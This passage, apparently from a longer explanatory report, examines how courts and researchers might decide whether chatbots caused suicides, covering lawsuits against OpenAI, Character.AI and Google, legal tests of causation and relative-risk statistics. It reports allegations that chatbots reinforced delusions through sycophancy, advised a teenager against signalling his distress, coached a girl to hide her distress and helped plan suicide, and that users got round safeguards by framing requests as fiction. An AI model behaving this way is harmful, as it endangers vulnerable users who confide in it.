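Someone who saw only group A could not tell how much of the rise from 100 to 156 came from the update. Group B read the same news and grew at the same speed, so the difference between 156 and 120 in weeks 5 to 8 isolates the update's effect. If growth and publicity alone had caused the rise, both groups would have had about 120.

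The same design could work for deaths if the company could find out which users had died. With 100 million people in each group, about 770 per group would die by suicide in four weeks at the background rate. A 30% rise would be obvious, but a 10% rise would go undetected about half the time.

OpenAI staggered its withdrawal of the April update by only hours. According to The Decoder, free users got the older version overnight, and paying users were due to get it later the same day. The arrival of GPT-5 may be more useful because free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, while subscribers could soon choose it again. Kirgis and colleagues were still testing GPT-4o through paid accounts that October.

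Researchers could compare how the rate of crises changed among all free users with how it changed among all subscribers. They should not compare only the people who went back to GPT-4o with everyone else, because those people may have been the most attached to it. Free users and subscribers differ in income and in how they use ChatGPT, so comparing them would provide weaker evidence than a random release. But the comparison needs no new experiment, and OpenAI may still have the records.

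## How do courts decide whether a chatbot caused a death?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide. Judges have ruled mainly on which claims may go ahead and which court should hear them. Courts can order a company to hand over records it would never share with researchers, and they have to decide a case even when the science is unsettled.

### The lawsuits so far

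In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her son Sewell Setzer. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all her claims proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. At this stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

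A jury is unlikely to decide whether the chatbot caused the death in Garcia's case either, because the case was reportedly settled. Fortune (2026), which calls the app "Companion.AI", reported that the company and Google settled with several families in January 2026 and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits so that one judge could manage the evidence and legal questions they share (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Each family still has to prove its own case. Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed the grouping. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits, perhaps including one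 that Murphy left out because he had seen no proof of proper notice. Murphy also paused most disputes over evidence and the wording of the complaints until a permanent judge took over.

In August, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT product liability cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There were about two dozen suits by then. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. The number of suits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have announced a trial date.

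Only some of the 33 suits concern a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight suits, over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Some of the other plaintiffs are survivors who say ChatGPT drove them into delusions.

Courts can treat the cause of each death as a separate question, even when the deaths are closely linked. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns whether it contributed to his. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to halt the federal suit because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). A chatbot could contribute to one death and not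 the other, for instance if a delusion it reinforced led someone to kill and fear of arrest then led to the suicide.

Google faces suits over its chatbot, Gemini. Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36. As O'Brien (2026) describes the complaint, Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions that ended with his suicide. Google had not filed an answer by April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). In November a 13-year-old girl sued over conversations on a Chromebook issued by her school. Her lawyers at EdTech Law Center allege on their page *Emma v. Google* (2026) that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She is alive, so unlike Setzer or Gavalas she could testify about what she would have done without the chatbot. The case is now in federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims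 Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 (Frances and Pierre, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that the product caused any particular death, so victories for the states would provide little evidence about how many suicides ChatGPT has caused.

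### The legal tests of cause

In a US civil case, a family has to persuade the jury that its claim is more likely true than not. The basic legal test of cause is the but-for test, which is a form of the counterfactual definition. The company's conduct counts as a cause if the person would have lived without it.

California judges usually tell juries to ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must have contributed more than trivially, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it (the "but-for" test). The exception is when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, yet courts hold both fire-setters responsible. A chatbot and an online forum that separately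 pushed the same person towards suicide might be a similar case.

The harm must also be of a kind the company could reasonably have foreseen. Garcia alleges in her complaint that her son's death was the predictable result of the app's design, according to her lawyers at Tech Justice Law. In a different kind of case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about a user who writes about suicide for months, particularly if the company's software flagged the messages, as the Raines allege.

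Older courts usually held that suicide was a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation, so nobody else was legally responsible even if their carelessness had led to it. Courts have since made several exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court accepted that a defendant could be liable for negligently causing a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. A defendant could also be liable for intentionally causing serious mental distress if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can be liable because taking charge of someone gives them a duty to keep that person safe.

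A chatbot company has not taken charge of its users in this way. The nearest precedent in California may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a 24-year-old man sued the pastors who had counselled him before his suicide. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than a pastor does. The families could reply that the pastors had not designed a product, sold it to millions of people and tested it on conversations about suicide. *Nally* also applies mainly to omissions, such as failing to refer someone to help, and gives less protection to a company whose chatbot actively encouraged a suicide.

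Four of the first eight suits rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. If a defendant broke a law that exists to prevent this kind of harm, the court can presume the defendant was negligent. But this law requires a deliberate act, and a chatbot's reply is not obviously a deliberate act by anyone at OpenAI, especially if the company trained the model to do the opposite. Even if a court presumes negligence, the family still has to prove that the negligence caused the death.

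### Is a chatbot a defective product?

The families' main theory is that the chatbot is a defective product. Under strict product liability, they do not have to prove that the company was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. The petition that led to the coordination of the San Francisco cases alleges several design defects in ChatGPT, including sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and constant availability that can displace human relationships. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of the risks.

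OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside these rules and require the families to prove negligence. Conway treated Character.AI as a product, but only where a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). This distinction is clear for a missing age check but much less clear for sycophancy, which is a trait of the model but reaches the user only as words. Conway's ruling does not bind Schulman, and in 2023 another California judge decided that social media platforms are not products for this purpose, although she let the families' negligence claims continue.

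Whichever design a family objects to, it has to show that a different design would have prevented the death. If the alleged defect is sycophancy, the family must compare ChatGPT with a less sycophantic ChatGPT, and the replays of old conversations on other models could help a jury imagine what would have happened. If the alleged defect is a missing warning, the family must show that someone would have acted on one. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died by suicide in April 2026, told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk. To assess that but-for claim, a jury would have to judge whether a teenager who used the chatbot for schoolwork would have stopped because of a warning.

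California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines as making this type of argument. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the family has shown that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits are greater. Evidence that the chatbot saved lives could be very relevant under this second test. For example, OpenAI might argue that the warmth that kept one user talking also prevented other users' deaths.

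The companies have four main defences.

Prior illness matters mostly to whether the chatbot caused the death. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law reported OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began several years before he used ChatGPT. If he would have died at about the same time anyway, ChatGPT was not a but-for cause. But vulnerability alone does not weaken a claim, because under the eggshell-skull rule a defendant who injures someone unusually fragile is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed.

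A company can also argue misuse as a defence, for instance if a user got round a safeguard by presenting a request as fiction. This defence usually works only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In their complaints, the states point out that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get round, which would make such misuse foreseeable. Repeated safety tests in which simulated users do the same thing would make it even more foreseeable.

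Companies also cite the help their chatbots offered. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that, according to Google, Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Such messages are good evidence that the company took some care, but weaker evidence that the chatbot didn't cause the death, because a person can receive many referrals and still act on a single reply that encouraged suicide.

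The broadest defence is free speech. Character.AI argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to die by suicide, according to an analysis from the think tank AEI. The company also argued that users have a right to receive what its characters write. Judge Conway was not persuaded, saying the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son*. Other judges may disagree, and Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about how such suits will end.

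A court could accept that a chatbot caused a death and still rule for the company because the chatbot's words are protected speech. Such a ruling would not mean the court found the words harmless.

### When does a statistic prove a case?

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts often start with the relative risk. Many treat a relative risk above 2 as showing that the exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's illness. They reason that, above 2, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without the exposure.

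share due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Suppose 100 people in an exposed group would have died anyway.

| Relative risk | Deaths among exposed people | Extra deaths | Share due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

If nothing else distinguishes one chatbot user's death from another, each has the same chance of being one of the extra deaths caused by chatbot use. To win, the family must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. A relative risk of 1.5 isn't enough, because the chance is only 33%, but a relative risk above 2 is, because it puts the chance above 50%.

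A federal appeals court applied this rule to California cases in 1995, when families alleged that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and the families had none. It accepted that a smaller relative risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual. Other courts are more flexible. In a 1992 case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court treated a relative risk of 2 as just one piece of evidence.

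A strict cutoff at a relative risk of 2 produces odd results across many cases. At a relative risk of 1.9, the exposure would cause 90 of every 190 deaths, and the company would pay for none. At 2.1, it would cause 110 of every 210, and the company would pay for all 210. A court could instead award every family a share of the damages equal to the probability that the exposure caused the death. The company's total payments would then roughly match the harm it had done, but US courts rarely do this, and many families would receive money for deaths the company did not cause.

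The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have a more basic objection. The formula counts only extra deaths, but an exposure can also cause a death that would have happened later anyway. In an invented example, 100 chatbot users would die by suicide in a given year without chatbots. Chatbots add 50 deaths and also bring 60 of the original 100 forward by a few months, within the same year. A study that counts deaths over the year finds a relative risk of 1.5, from which the formula attributes 33% of the deaths to chatbots. But chatbots caused 110 of the 150 deaths, or 73%, to happen when they did. Greenland and Robins showed that researchers cannot determine from ordinary epidemiological data how many deaths were brought forward, so the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation.

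The formula's share is also too low if chatbots saved some lives. If they saved 20, they would have caused at least 70 of the same 150 deaths, or 47%.

The objection is mathematically correct, but its legal consequences are smaller than one might expect from the numbers. Courts can hold a company liable for hastening a death, but damages depend partly on how much life the person lost. If someone would have died by suicide three months later anyway, the family may win the case and receive little. Also, 33% is a minimum only if the relative risk of 1.5 measures the chatbot's effect. If half of the excess risk comes from depressed people seeking out chatbots, the relative risk due to the chatbot is 1.25 and the minimum falls to 20%.

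### What if there is no relative risk?

Nobody has measured the relative risk of suicide for any kind of chatbot use, so neither side can use the formula. The lack of a measurement doesn't show that the relative risk is 1, which would mean that chatbot use isn't associated with any change in suicide risk. But the family has the burden of proof, so the company wins if the jury has no evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

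In a typical case about a chemical, the plaintiff has to show general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause the type of harm alleged, before a jury may consider whether it harmed a particular person. The evidence for general causation is usually epidemiology. OpenAI could ask the court to require the same order of proof for chatbots. It could then argue that the families' expert witnesses have no scientific basis for saying that chatbots cause suicide, and ask the judge to exclude their testimony.

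The families reply, with good reason, that people do not need a statistical study to know that words can influence a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with a suicide after he had changed his mind. The judge had no estimate of how much such messages raise the risk of suicide, and he had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit. The state's highest court upheld the conviction and rejected Carter's free-speech argument. Minnesota's Supreme Court was more protective of speech in 2014, when it struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but kept the ban on assisting it.

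The decisive moment in Carter's case came when her boyfriend was undecided. The most persuasive evidence in a chatbot case would similarly show a person hesitating, the chatbot arguing against getting help, and the person acting soon afterwards. The reply that the Raines emphasise, in which ChatGPT advised Adam against leaving a sign for his family to find, is close to this pattern. Cases that rest on months of flattery or isolation have no such moment, so a study of large groups would help them much more.

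The missing statistics matter less when the harm has a well-understood physical mechanism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Stopping anti-seizure medicine can be fatal, and showing this doesn't require a study of chatbots. The parents mainly have to prove that their daughter followed the schedule and that she would not have stopped the medicine otherwise.

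A family could also use a relative risk for a specific chatbot behavior instead of for chatbot use in general. In the invented comparison of logs from people who died and people who survived, advice to keep suicidal thoughts secret had an odds ratio of 3.9. If confounding did not explain this association, about 74% of the deaths that followed such advice would be due to the advice. That figure would help only families whose relative's logs contain the advice, but it would help them far more than an average over all users.

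### Two people with different histories

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old living in Rabieh, Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to Focal News's summary of the complaint, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. In late March 2026, he allegedly told it about suicidal thoughts, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

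The other case concerns a Californian man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) appears to describe the same suit.

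Most readers will probably find it easier to believe that ChatGPT made the difference for Habib, because there is no other obvious explanation. Whether they are right depends on how a chatbot's effect combines with existing risk. The table uses invented risks for two groups of people who had a month of harmful conversations, one with no history of illness and one with bipolar disorder.

| | No history | Bipolar disorder |
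|---|---|---|
| Suicides per 100,000 in that month without the chatbot | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of deaths due to the chatbot if it adds 10 per 100,000 to both | 99% | 33% |
| Share if it triples both risks | 67% | 67% |
| Share if it adds 40 per 100,000, but only to people with the illness | 0% | 67% |

If a chatbot adds the same amount of risk to everyone, the lack of any history of illness is very strong evidence that the chatbot caused the death. If it multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, history makes no difference. If it is dangerous only to people who are already ill, the death of someone with no history of illness probably has another cause that nobody has found. The last possibility is plausible because chatbots seem to worsen delusions mostly in people who have already started to develop them. Researchers do not know which of the three possibilities is closest to the truth.

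"No history" can also mean that nobody noticed a problem. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that more than half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition, so many suicides look unexplained whether or not a chatbot was involved. A 15-year-old may hide depression from his parents, and the description of Habib comes from lawyers suing on his family's behalf.

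Mathias's logs might still provide good evidence. His father, Charbel Habib, counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that Mathias wrote about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. If ChatGPT introduced the idea and Mathias later adopted it, that would suggest the chatbot influenced how he thought. But he could also have found the idea in the book about Marcus Aurelius. A reviewer would need to check whether Mathias or ChatGPT used the words first, and whether he had written about suffering anywhere else before the conversations changed.

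The model version also matters. His lawyers link the San Francisco cases to GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026. If his last conversations were with a newer model, the research on GPT-4o's sycophancy would be of little use in explaining his death, and his lawyers would need evidence about that model.

The man with bipolar disorder has a less striking story but may provide better evidence. His medical records should show how often he had manic episodes before ChatGPT existed, how long they lasted and whether he attempted suicide during any of them. The episode with ChatGPT stands out if earlier episodes of similar severity passed without an attempt, but not if he attempted suicide in several of them. Unlike Habib, he can also answer questions under oath about what he was thinking, although his answers might be unreliable because he is the plaintiff and was delusional at the time.

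The two histories also create different legal problems. Habib's lawyers may find it easier to prove that ChatGPT was a but-for cause. But they say that philosophical conversations convinced a healthy boy that death was freedom, and OpenAI could describe the same events as a decision he reached by reasoning, which under the old rule breaks the chain of causation. The lawyers' best response is his age, since courts are less willing to treat a child's decision as fully voluntary. Someone in a manic or delusional state is a much better fit for the traditional exception for people who cannot control their actions. But that plaintiff would have difficulty proving that the chatbot caused or worsened the state, and that the illness alone would not have done so.

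### Lawsuits as a source of data

Lawsuits have already produced evidence that no researcher could have obtained. Most of what outsiders know about Adam Raine's conversations, including the claim that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages, comes from his parents' suit. In their San Francisco petition, the families say they expect the parties to exchange terabytes of data and question employees under oath. If OpenAI has internal tests comparing how two model versions responded to suicidal users, or estimates of how often its safeguards fail, lawyers can demand them. Such documents could reveal more about general causation than any individual case.

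Lawsuits are an extremely unrepresentative sample of deaths. Even a family that has found the logs has to persuade a lawyer that the case is worth the expense. According to Focal News, Habib's family spent three months without information while the Lebanese authorities examined his devices, and only later reached American lawyers. Of the 33 cases, his was the first from the Middle East. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, it seems likely to have contributed to others there.

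Lawyers favor cases with striking exchanges. Suppose that 10,000 people discuss suicide with a chatbot and then die, and that the chatbot gave a seriously harmful reply in 5% of their logs. Families find 1,000 of the logs, of which 50 contain such a reply. If lawyers accept 90% of those 50 cases and 1% of the rest, they will file about 55 suits, and 45 of them, or 82%, will involve a seriously harmful reply. Someone who relied on these filings would think such replies were about 16 times as common among the deaths as they were. This would be true even if none of the replies had caused a death.

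The growing number of suits is also a poor measure of harm. Frances and Pierre knew of at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving seven deaths by suicide. A year later, the San Francisco cases alone numbered more than three times that many suits. Publicity, and law firms that specialise in these cases, could explain the increase even if the number of deaths had fallen. EdTech Law Center's page about the suit against Google, for example, opens with a link for parents whose children have been harmed by a school computer. Families abroad are also starting to sue in California, among them a Canadian mother whose case is reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. California generally gives families two years to bring a wrongful-death claim, so many deaths from before late 2024 will never appear in the count.

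A verdict would give researchers limited evidence about whether a chatbot caused a death. In a California civil case, nine of the twelve jurors must agree, and they need only find that causation is more likely than not. If juries estimated probabilities perfectly and found for the family in 100 cases where the probability of causation was 60%, they would be wrong about causation in about 40. A verdict for the company could mean that the jury doubted the chatbot caused the death or that it found no defect. Verdict forms with separate questions about defect and causation would at least show which one decided the case.

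Most suits will probably settle before a verdict. A settlement spares a family years of litigation and public argument over a child's private messages, but it usually ends the exchange of documents, and confidentiality terms can keep what the lawyers have already seen from becoming public. When Character.AI and Google settled, the public had the complaints and a few rulings, but no tested evidence about what had caused the deaths.

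A settlement can still make evidence public. The 1998 settlement between US states and the tobacco companies required the companies to put millions of internal documents online, and researchers still use them. A family suing alone has little power to insist on such a term, and may not want its own documents published. The nine states suing OpenAI are in a stronger position to ask the company to publish its safety tests, error rates and experiments on different model versions, with users' conversations removed.
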